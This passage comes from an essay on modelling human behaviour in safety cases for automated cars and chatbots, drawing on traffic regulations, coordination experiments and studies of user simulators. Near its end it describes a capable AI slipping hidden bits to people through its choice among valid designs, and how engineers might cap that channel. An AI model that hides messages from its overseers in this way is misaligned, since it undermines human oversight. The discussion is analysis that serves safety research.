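The braking limit for vehicles is far too low to use in a safety guarantee because nobody made an emergency stop in front of another car during those three hours. Ordinary cars can brake about four times as hard. With a limit of 2.01, the car ahead would brake more gently than the rear car in the RSS example, so the formula above would no longer apply. Calculating the two cars' movements directly gives a required gap of about 1.5 metres, even at 50 km/h. The data and method produce that gap, but no sensible engineer would accept it.

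The pedestrian limit has the opposite problem. It is 8.24 metres per second (about 30 km/h), four times the speed that Koschi and Althoff assume by default. A fit student could run that fast, but the limit is a maximum, so it could have come from a single sprinter or tracking error.

More data would help, but only slowly. If 328 drivers are a random sample, the chance that the next one will brake harder than all of them is 1 in 329. The same driver can appear several times in the recordings, so the real chance is probably higher. Reducing it to 1 in a million would take recordings of about a million encounters under similar conditions. Certad and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories are too small to rely on, including one with three pedestrians who walked along the road ahead of a car. Their figures are a reasonable starting point for test scenarios, but for rare and dangerous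 behaviour an engineer also has to consider what vehicles and people can physically do.

### The UN's test for automated vehicles

Measurement alone therefore can't determine the limits, and regulators have taken a different approach. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. It forbids the system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable." This standard combines foreseeability and precautions, which courts consider separately.

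Regulation No. 157 also turns the test into numbers. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v_rel is the speed at which the cars are approaching each other, in metres per second. The formula allows the system 0.35 seconds to respond and then expects it to brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the approach speed is 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. Under this rule, the system doesn't have to avoid a car that cuts in any closer.

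The regulation allows the system to operate only on roads where pedestrians are prohibited, yet requires it to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, about walking pace. Its drafters rejected the assumption that people obey the prohibition, but this requirement does not cover someone who runs across the motorway.

The newest rules cover automated driving much more broadly. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain.

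One of the two still has to pass a six-month objection period, which began when the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 28 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object, it will count as adopted and take effect in late January 2027.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes the January draft's central principle that an automated system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver." *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, links this benchmark to the older test of avoiding foreseeable and preventable harm. A competent driver expects some jaywalking, so a system that ignored jaywalkers could hardly meet the benchmark.

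### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the RSS limits, because they determine what any driver, human or automated, may assume about others. The values could differ between people and machines, and between dry and icy roads. Weast would also adjust them to local driving habits, since a normal following distance in Germany may not be normal in Italy. Adjusting to local habits is sensible for comfort, but it could also build bad habits into the model. In a city where drivers follow too closely, it would give the car less room to stop.

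The new UN rules leave more of the choice to manufacturers. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. Manufacturers instead have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the other main duties as a safety management system, testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after sale. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

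This flexibility is understandable, because no committee could write a formula like the cut-in rule for every situation in a city. But it lets a company that benefits from smooth, fast rides choose the limits, while pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk. Regulators don't need to set every value, but they should at least require each safety case to list the limits and the evidence behind them, so that an outsider can see, for example, whether the model assumes that pedestrians never run.

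### When someone exceeds a limit

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that if the car ahead brakes harder than a_front, the proof no longer holds and a crash may follow. In the earlier example, suppose the designers chose a limit of 6 and the automated car keeps the required gap of 32 metres. The car ahead then brakes at 8 and stops in 8.3 metres less than the designers allowed for. If the automated car brakes at only 4, the worst case they assumed, it hits the stopped car at about 29 km/h.

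It would probably do better than that, because 4 is the minimum braking the model requires. Braking at about 4.7 after the response time would avoid the collision. The fifth RSS rule also requires a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another, and Weast explains that this covers drivers who exceed the assumed limits. The car might brake harder or change lanes. RSS therefore offers some protection outside B but no guarantee, and it works best when the excess is small. A pedestrian who suddenly runs from behind a van may leave no room for either manoeuvre.

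Braking harder than the assumed limit doesn't settle who is liable either. A manufacturer could argue that such hard braking was unforeseeable, but a court would compare the limit with what the public is entitled to expect. A limit of 6 metres per second squared would be hard to defend on a dry road, because Uber's Volvo could brake at about 9 and many cars now brake hard automatically in an emergency. Allowing for 9 would have required a gap of about 43 metres, 11 metres more than the designers chose.

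## The view that models should be fitted to observed behaviour

Formulas such as RSS need limits on how people move, and somebody has to choose them. The third view would replace much of that judgement with measurement. Developers would record what people do around a system, or around something similar, and fit the human model to the recordings. The fitted model gives each behaviour b a probability, so developers can estimate the total risk:

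P(harm) = Σ P(b) × P(harm | b),

where the sum covers every behaviour in the model. Jaywalking then counts in proportion to how common and how dangerous it is, whatever the law says about it. The guaranteed safe AI framework doesn't use P(b), because it limits the harm from each behaviour separately. Learned Hand's comparison does need it, so measurements of misbehaviour are useful even to a developer who prefers the foreseeability view.

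Researchers can test how much a good fit matters by running the same system with real people and with a substitute for them. They have done this in detail with a cooking game and with chatbots.

### Overcooked and the cost of expecting a perfect partner

Game-playing AI systems often learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that this is poor preparation for working with people. In a competitive game, an agent can safely expect perfect play, because an opponent's mistake can only help it. In one of their examples, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent errs. In a cooperative game, it aims for 8 points, which it can get only if its partner makes the best move, and gets 1 when the partner errs. Driving is closer to the cooperative game, since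 everyone involved in a collision loses.

The researchers tested the idea with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The five kitchens included one so cramped that the players easily collided and another where neither player could finish a soup alone.

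For each kitchen, the researchers collected about 16 games played by pairs of people and split the games into two sets. They trained a program on each set to imitate the players, a technique known as behaviour cloning. They used one imitation as the training partner for a new agent and kept the other to stand in for a person during testing.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled even to match the simple imitation program. The agent trained on the human model did much better. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one.

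The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The agent trained on the human model scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the difference shrank because people adapt. For example, self-play agents carrying soup kept to one route to the counter even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The simulated stand-in could not learn, so it made the self-play agents look worse than they were with people.

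A human model can also do damage if a system relies on it too heavily. The researchers built a planner that assumed its partner would behave exactly like the first imitation. When they paired the planner with the second imitation, it got stuck in loops and could score very badly.

The main result has another possible explanation. The imitation made random mistakes, and these may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the mistakes resembled human ones. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but accepted that enough variety in training might recover most of the lost performance.

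Later work supports that possibility. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues at the University of Washington trained an agent in many generated kitchens with a varied group of simulated partners, some skilled and some still learning. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, it scored highest of six agents, although it had never trained in those kitchens. The experiment shows that an agent can work well with people without recordings of them, if its simulated partners vary enough. It doesn't show that variety is better than human data, because none of the six agents had trained on a model of human players.

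*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at Sun Yat-sen University, uses a language model to write the human model as if-then rules. The rules predict the partner's next move and then choose a move to complement it. In one kitchen, with AI partners, an agent using these rules averaged 182 points, compared with 155 for self-play and 131 for behaviour cloning. A reader can also see which prediction led to which move, as with a hand-written world model.

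The 2019 warning against expecting a perfect partner has held up well. The evidence that the remedy must be recordings of people is weaker.

### The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

Recordings are expensive, so many researchers start from a formula instead. The Boltzmann model assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If option i has a value of r_i to the person, then

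P(i) = exp(β × r_i) / Σ exp(β × r_j),

where the sum covers all the options. The number β sets how reliably people choose well. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Suppose the routes take 12, 10 and 15 minutes, each minute lowers a route's value by one unit, and β is 1. The model gives B a probability of 88 percent, A 12 percent and C less than 1 percent. Under the model, the chance of the person taking route A four days in a row is about 1 in 5,000. If this happens, the model still gives B a probability of 88 percent on the fifth day. It treats every choice of A as a separate random error, so it can't learn that the person has a habit.

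People often depart from the best choice out of habit. If a commuter crosses the road between the same two bus stops every morning, a model that treats each crossing as an independent mistake will be wrong every morning. Laidlaw and Dragan found this weakness in the Boltzmann model when they tested it on recorded games of *Overcooked*. It predicted people's moves no better than random guessing in all three kitchens they studied.

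Their alternative applies the formula to whole patterns of behaviour, called policies, instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the average total value that a person following policy π would receive. The model begins by favouring good policies, then revises its estimate as it observes the person. In the extreme case where everyone always repeats their choice, seeing route A once would raise its probability for the next day from 12 to 100 percent. The actual model is less abrupt because it also allows for inconsistency.

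This version predicted moves in the recorded games nearly as well as behaviour cloning did, without using any recordings from those kitchens in advance. It adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. But it works only if the person's goal is known, and it assumes that they are fairly good at achieving it. The goal is obvious in *Overcooked*, whereas a pedestrian might be heading for a bus, a friend or a dropped phone. The model also needs some data on a person's behaviour before it can adapt to them, and a driver usually sees a particular pedestrian only once.

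### Simulated customers and real ones

Chatbot developers now routinely use language models to simulate users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with people on tau-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. The researchers kept the same agent, GPT-5.2, and the same 165 tasks, but had 451 people play the customers.

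The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable, which is about two-fifths fewer failures than with people. The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o, one of the models that played them, differed from people in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
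|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. When things went wrong, people complained more, while simulators politely tried something else.

These faults are not easy to fix. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained to imitate people produced success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing; one of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In a small trial, the researchers told a simulator how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

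The success rates are a rough measure, because participants rated as successful about 71 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures. But the program graded people's conversations and simulated ones by the same rule, so the comparison is still informative. A greater limitation is that participants were acting out instructions, and customers with their own money at stake might be more careful or angrier.

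Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers graded each task by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of American participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0 percent on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs.

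Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Across these two groups of tasks, weighted equally, the simulated success rate is 30 percent and the human rate 34.9 percent, which looks like a close match. To avoid this, Seshadri and colleagues average the size of the gap at each level of difficulty:

error = Σ w_i × |human_i − simulated_i|,

where w_i is the share of human attempts at level i. For the same two groups the error is 25.9 percentage points.

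Some of the underestimate may be chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, which puts the task in the hardest group. Chance is less likely to explain the overestimate. The agent succeeded in about 68 percent of all retail tasks with simulated customers, so more runs would probably have raised the 60 percent group's success rate, moving it further from the human result.

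The errors also varied between groups of people. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. For speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. The simulation was also less accurate for the Black speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points against 11.7 for the white speakers. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A human model can therefore fit the average user fairly well and still hide a much higher failure rate for some users.

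The study's most useful result for a safety engineer may be about who caused the failures. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone in 62 percent of the human conversations and 40 percent of the simulated ones. People misunderstood, left things out or followed only part of their instructions. A developer who tested only with simulators would spend time correcting the agent's own mistakes and miss many cases where the agent needed to handle a customer's mistakes better.

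### Medical advice and the perfectly informative patient

The same problem is more serious when the user is ill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or their usual sources.

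When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the group without the models. Users often gave incomplete descriptions and did not always act on a correct suggestion. Simulated patients did not predict these failures.

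Testing a medical model on a complete written case assumes that patients will report every relevant symptom. This is a kind of compliance assumption, although patients who leave out a symptom break no rule and may not know that it matters. Some tests now include more realistic complications. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were almost 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. This method is useful for testing the effect of a known habit, but clinicians wrote the cases, so it can't show what real patients would leave out.

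Developers can learn how people use a chatbot by watching them. For *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, researchers in Beijing held sessions with 20 patients and caregivers and 16 community health workers. Participants had trouble starting a conversation, correcting the chatbot's errors and steering the discussion, and the team redesigned the chatbot to address those difficulties. There is less evidence on what people do with a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of whether people follow the advice relied largely on what participants said they intended to do.

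### Why simulated people seem too rational

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several language models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of real human decisions. The choices the models produced when simulating people, and those they predicted people would make, were more rational than people's actual choices, even though the models had learned from vast amounts of human writing.

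Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectations of how others act, which also assume too much rationality. A developer may find a simulated conversation convincing because it fits these mistaken expectations, so only a comparison with real behaviour will expose the error.

Newer models still have the problem, though the results are mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models trained to reason step by step consistently choose the option with the highest expected gain unless told otherwise. Such a model would choose a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $45, because the gamble is worth $50 on average, while many people would take the $45. Prompting the models to act on an emotion such as fear strongly shifted their choices. Adjusting their internal representations gave more human-like results, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

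Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models were more human-like in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A simulator might therefore reproduce a driver's dislike of risk but not their mistaken belief that the car can handle roadworks. The mistaken belief is often more important for predicting misuse.

### Traffic simulators and official figures

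Far more recordings exist of traffic than of customer service. A learned traffic simulator takes the recent movements of everyone in a scene and generates what they might do next. Developers can then change the automated car's actions and see what follows. They can't do this with a plain recording, because everyone else's movements are already fixed.

Waymo (2026) describes an ambitious version of this approach, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, and it produces matching camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a vehicle travelling the wrong way, a reckless driver leaving the road and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus.

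Such a simulator can show whether the car copes with a wrong-way driver, P(harm | b), but not how often it will meet one, P(b), because the engineer chooses how many wrong-way drivers to simulate. The frequencies have to come from other sources, and governments already collect them for some kinds of rule-breaking.

Britain's Department for Transport uses automatic counters to measure speeds where traffic flows freely. In 2023, nearly half of cars exceeded the speed limit on motorways and on 30 mph roads, while about a tenth did so on single-carriageway roads with the national limit. In the US, observers for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration watched passing cars in 2023 and found that about 8 percent of front-seat occupants were not wearing a seat belt.

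These figures show that a model can't assume everyone obeys the rules, or apply a single rate to every rule and road. The speed figures describe drivers who are free to choose their speed, so they would overstate speeding in a traffic jam.

Official figures on more dangerous behaviour often count only the crashes. Red-light running killed 1,149 people in the United States in 2022, but that figure leaves out the many drivers who ran a red light without hitting anyone. Cameras can count those drivers, but only at the junctions where they are installed, just as the drone study in Aachen covered only one campus.

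### Rare violations

The strongest objection to fitting a model to observed behaviour is that the most dangerous behaviour may be missing from the data. If something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. A behaviour they had never encountered could still occur as often as once every 67 million miles, or about 45,000 times a year over the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive annually. A model fitted only to Waymo's drives might give that behaviour a probability of almost zero.

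Developers can reduce the problem by estimating frequency and danger separately. Suppose cameras show that a car meets a red-light runner once in 100,000 junctions. A developer simulates 1,000 such encounters and the car crashes in 20 of them. The risk per junction from red-light runners is then

1/100,000 × 20/1,000 = 1 in 5 million.

A simulation of ordinary traffic, with violations at their natural frequency, would need about 5 million junctions to produce one crash of this kind. Simulating the violation deliberately takes 1,000 runs and gives a better estimate.

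The calculation works only for behaviour that someone has thought to include, and only if the simulated red-light runners drive like real ones. Learning from general video helps Waymo represent events that its cars have never recorded. But a simulated wrong-way driver may look realistic without reacting to headlights as a real driver would, and the company's announcement includes no measure of how closely its simulated people behave like real ones. A developer would do better to vary the simulated driver's reactions widely than to trust the most likely one. Some researchers go further and use recordings to estimate a set of behaviours instead of a single prediction.

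### People change once a system is in use

A fitted model describes how people behaved in the conditions in which they were recorded. In *Overcooked*, people needed only a few minutes to learn an agent's habits and work around them, which helped the agent. But adaptation can also make things worse. Uber's operators had less reason to watch the road as the car did more of the driving, and Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would take advantage of cars that always stop.

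Data collected before a system's release cannot show for certain how people will respond to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new games played with the latest agent and retraining the human model on them. The equivalent for a car or a chatbot is to keep measuring misuse after release and update the human model when the rates change.

Each time a developer retrains the model, the update can change people's behaviour again. If pedestrians step out more often once they trust the car to stop, and the developer responds by making it stop even more readily, they may step out more often still. The model would always describe how people treated the previous version. Recording trends as well as rates would help, as would testing the car against more rule-breaking than anyone has yet observed.

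### Predicting a violation and committing one

A system that learns from people may learn to break rules itself. Tesla's rolling stops are the best-known example of an automated car adopting a common human violation. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping. In October 2020 Tesla gave some users of its Full Self-Driving software a function that made the car do the same at junctions where every road has a stop sign.

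According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's account, the car could pass through the junction at up to 5.6 mph. It could do this only if the driver had switched the function on, every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the function in 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

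A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reported that the software might still fail to stop completely at junctions, and might also drive straight on from a turn-only lane or break speed limits. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) records that the agency had raised concerns about four road situations and asked for the recall.

Tesla designed the rolling stop deliberately, so it doesn't show that the company's cars picked up the habit from recordings. But software trained to imitate drivers could learn to roll through stops without anyone deciding that it should. If 40 percent of the drivers in the training data roll through a certain kind of junction, a planner that matches them closely will do the same about 40 percent of the time.

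The remedy is to keep the model of other people separate from the rules for the system's own conduct. At a four-way stop, a self-driving car should allow for another driver rolling through, but should itself stop. Its developers can train the prediction software on every recording, including those of traffic violations, and train the planner only on driving they would accept from the car. They can then check each planned action against the traffic rules. Discarding the recorded violations would make the car follow the law more closely but leave it unprepared for drivers who break it.

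Chatbots need the same separation. A user simulator should reproduce impatience, fear and attempts to get round the rules, because real users show them. The assistant being tested should recognise this behaviour without adopting it. *Sparks of Rationality* notes that human-like emotional biases may be desirable in a model that simulates people, but few users would want them in a financial adviser.

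A car may sometimes have good reason to break a traffic rule. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist, where passing would mean crossing a double yellow line into an empty oncoming lane. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about crossing the line. The researchers propose letting automated vehicles depart from the law in limited ways when strict compliance would undermine something important and the departure is justified.

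On that approach, if many drivers do something, that is a reason to predict it but not to copy it. Tesla tried to justify rolling stops as safe by setting conditions meant to ensure that the car rolled through only when nobody was near. But that depended on the car's sensors missing no one. A full stop takes a few seconds and gives the car another chance to detect a cyclist it has missed.

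## The view that systems should be safe whatever people do

A human model fitted to recordings can miss behaviour that nobody has recorded yet. The fourth view avoids this by including every physically possible behaviour in the set B. The proof then covers every trip, so d is zero and the bound on harm stays at e. The guarantee holds even when people break rules, because the proof doesn't assume that they follow them. Developers also don't have to argue about which behaviour is foreseeable, and a child who runs into the road gets the same protection as an adult who waits.

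The drawback is how little a system can do if it has to be safe against everything.

### Worst-case reachability

Engineers can check a car's planned path against every possible movement of a pedestrian in four steps:

1. Start with every position the pedestrian might occupy now, allowing for sensor error.
2. Add every place they could get to in the next fraction of a second, moving in any direction at any speed up to a maximum.
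3. Repeat from the enlarged set until the end of the planned path.
4. Reject the plan if the car would overlap the set at any moment.

If a pedestrian can move at up to u metres per second and turn instantly, the set of places she could reach in t seconds is a circle with a radius of u × t metres. If her top speed is 2 metres per second, she could be anywhere within 6 metres after 3 seconds, an area of about 113 square metres. If she is standing half a metre from the kerb, the circle extends 5.5 metres into the road, across the near lane and most of the far one. A car that has to avoid the whole circle can rarely drive past a pavement with people on it.

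The car can do a little better by planning to stop. Suppose it only has to stop before she could reach its side, and that it responds in half a second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

| Gap between pedestrian and car | Time she needs to reach it | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 s | Cannot move |
| 2 m | 1.0 s | 14 km/h |
| 3 m | 1.5 s | 29 km/h |

Even these speeds apply only if she walks. At 8 metres per second, roughly the fastest crossing in the Aachen recordings, the circle after 3 seconds is 16 times as large, and the car could not move while anyone was within 4 metres of it. So supporters of this view still have to choose a maximum speed, and a low one brings back the problem they wanted to avoid.

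Worst-case sets are more practical over very short periods. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes Volvo's City Safety, which worked out everywhere the car could be within the next half-second and predicted a collision if a detected object lay inside that area. The system did this only below 35 mph, because at higher speeds the area becomes so large that the car would keep intervening. This is a sensible way to trigger emergency braking, but half a second is too short for planning a route past a row of pedestrians.

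### Reachable sets estimated from observed people

Legal-behaviour prediction shrinks the circle by excluding unlawful movements. Another option is to exclude movements people rarely or never make. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues recorded 1,000 lane changes by ten people in a driving simulator and wrote a program that finds the smallest area containing a chosen share of the recorded paths. They compared the area's size with that of a generic reachable set based on the car's current speed, and checked how often new paths stayed inside the area.

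| Manoeuvre | Recorded paths kept | Reduction in area | New paths that stayed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | All | 64% | 98% |
| Keeping lane | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| Changing lane | All | 11% | 84% |
| Changing lane | 90% | 43% | 68% |

The first row is the most encouraging, but 98 percent is far from a guarantee. If a drive includes 100 independent encounters, the chance that every driver stays inside the predicted area is only about 13 percent. Discarding a tenth of the paths made the lane-keeping area slightly smaller and left more than a quarter of new paths outside it. The program also tends to discard the paths with the most extreme steering first, including the sudden swerves that another car most needs to be ready for.

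In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to pedestrians at a large junction in Tianjin, China. They sorted recorded walks into types of behaviour, such as crossing to the left, not crossing and crossing illegally. To predict where a pedestrian might go, their program uses only past walks of the same type that began nearby in a similar direction. Their baseline uses all the walks that began nearby, so the area it predicts is already smaller than a true worst case could be.

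For a pedestrian at one corner of the junction, the baseline set averaged 652 square metres. The sets for single types of behaviour averaged 19 to 141 square metres, which is 78 to 97 percent smaller. At two other starting points, some sets shrank by less than half. Over longer predictions, pedestrians were outside the predicted area more than four times as often with the smaller sets, about 9 percent of the time compared with 2 percent for the baseline.

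Söderlund and colleagues prove that their set contains everywhere the pedestrian can go, but only if the software has identified the type of behaviour correctly, the labels on the old recordings are right, and those recordings include the most extreme movements. A pedestrian who changes her mind breaks the first condition. The researchers left that software to future work. They also removed people moving slower than 0.5 metres per second, which excluded most people standing beside the crossings, even though someone who steps off the kerb from a standstill gives a driver the least warning.

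Their estimates were worst for illegal crossing. From one starting point, the set averaged 750 square metres with a standard deviation of 2,242, probably because the program had too few recordings or the recordings differed too much. This is a serious weakness because rule-breaking is the behaviour this view is meant to cover.

### Dividing responsibility between drivers

A car can expect other drivers to help avoid a crash, instead of predicting a smaller area. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a number h that measures the safety margin between two cars. In the paper's tests, h is the shortest distance there would be between the cars over the next second if both coasted, minus a minimum distance of 0.4 metres. The cars are safe while h is at least zero. To keep it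 there, a controller limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

Both drivers affect h. A worst-case controller must respect the limit even if the other driver does the most dangerous thing possible. The alternative is to write the limit as

c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0,

where each c contains the effect of one car's own steering and braking, plus half of everything else. Car 1 must then keep c₁ ≥ γ₁ and car 2 must keep c₂ ≥ γ₂, with γ₁ + γ₂ ≥ 0. If both do so, adding the two conditions gives the original limit. A positive γ means that a driver carries more than an even share.

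The researchers trained a program to estimate the shares from recordings of traffic in Boston. It gave more responsibility to the car behind than to the car in front, and more to a car waiting at a junction than to one already crossing. They then deliberately made the car's main planner too aggressive and tested three controllers in 120 simulated scenes of ten seconds each.

| | Worst case | Even shares | Learned shares |
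|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 290 | 309 | 308 |
| Safety violations | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Time off the road surface | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

With learned shares, the car covered 6 percent more distance than with the worst-case controller and had the same rate of violations. But the controllers' violation rates appear to represent one, three and one of the 120 runs, which is too few to rank them on safety. The results show more clearly that a car that always planned for the worst would behave very differently from the traffic around it, since human drivers in the recordings broke the worst-case limit 44 percent of the time and the learned one about 10 percent. The worst-case controller also spent the most time off the road, perhaps because it steered to avoid dangers that didn't occur.

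The car gives up protection from a driver who doesn't do their share. The proof by Cosner and colleagues holds only if every driver meets their own condition, so it assumes compliance with a rule, even though that rule comes from Boston's driving habits rather than the law. The tests treated everyone on the road as a vehicle, so they offer no evidence about pedestrians.

### Systems that talk to people

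Physics limits how far a pedestrian can walk in three seconds, but no comparable limit is known for what a person might believe or do after reading a message. To prove that a chatbot will never manipulate anyone, a verifier would need what researchers in formal methods call a sound overapproximation of human psychology. This is a model that includes every reaction a person could have, though it may also include some that nobody would. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build such a model.

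Nora Ammann defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be sound without being exact, as when it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. But she concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out across a large group. She also doubts that it can produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

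For AI systems capable enough to exploit human psychology, she proposes limiting what they can communicate. Suppose engineers ask such a system to design a part, and 1,024 designs would meet the specification. The system could pass on 10 bits of hidden information through its choice of design, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it must also prove that its solution is the only valid one, it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit. If that proof is too difficult, engineers could instead cap the information the choice can carry.

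One reader commented on the essay that the model would therefore assume that no message shorter than N bits can harm a person's mind, and that the operators would stop using the system after N answers. Nobody knows a safe value for N, as the reader pointed out, and a system could also leak information through how long it takes to reply. Another reader, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible."

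The one-bit limit is a coherent answer for engineering designs, but it works by removing almost all conversation. By the usual estimate of about one bit per letter, a chatbot's 300-word reply carries more than 1,000 bits, so a company could not sell a working chatbot under Ammann's limit.

Some systems that take requests from people can be safe without any model of the person. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the example of a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of harmless sequences, and a gatekeeper, a program between the AI and the machine, would block everything else, even if a user lied, pleaded or persuaded the AI to help. The guarantee depends on the list being right and on nobody tampering with the hardware. Researchers would also lose access to useful sequences that the board had not yet approved. The view is most convincing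 in cases like this, where the harm has to pass through one point that engineers can control. Bad advice has no such point because the harm happens when the user acts on it.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, people who carry out an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts consider an activity abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates large risks for others however carefully people carry it out. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand and rubble from blasting that hits a passer-by.

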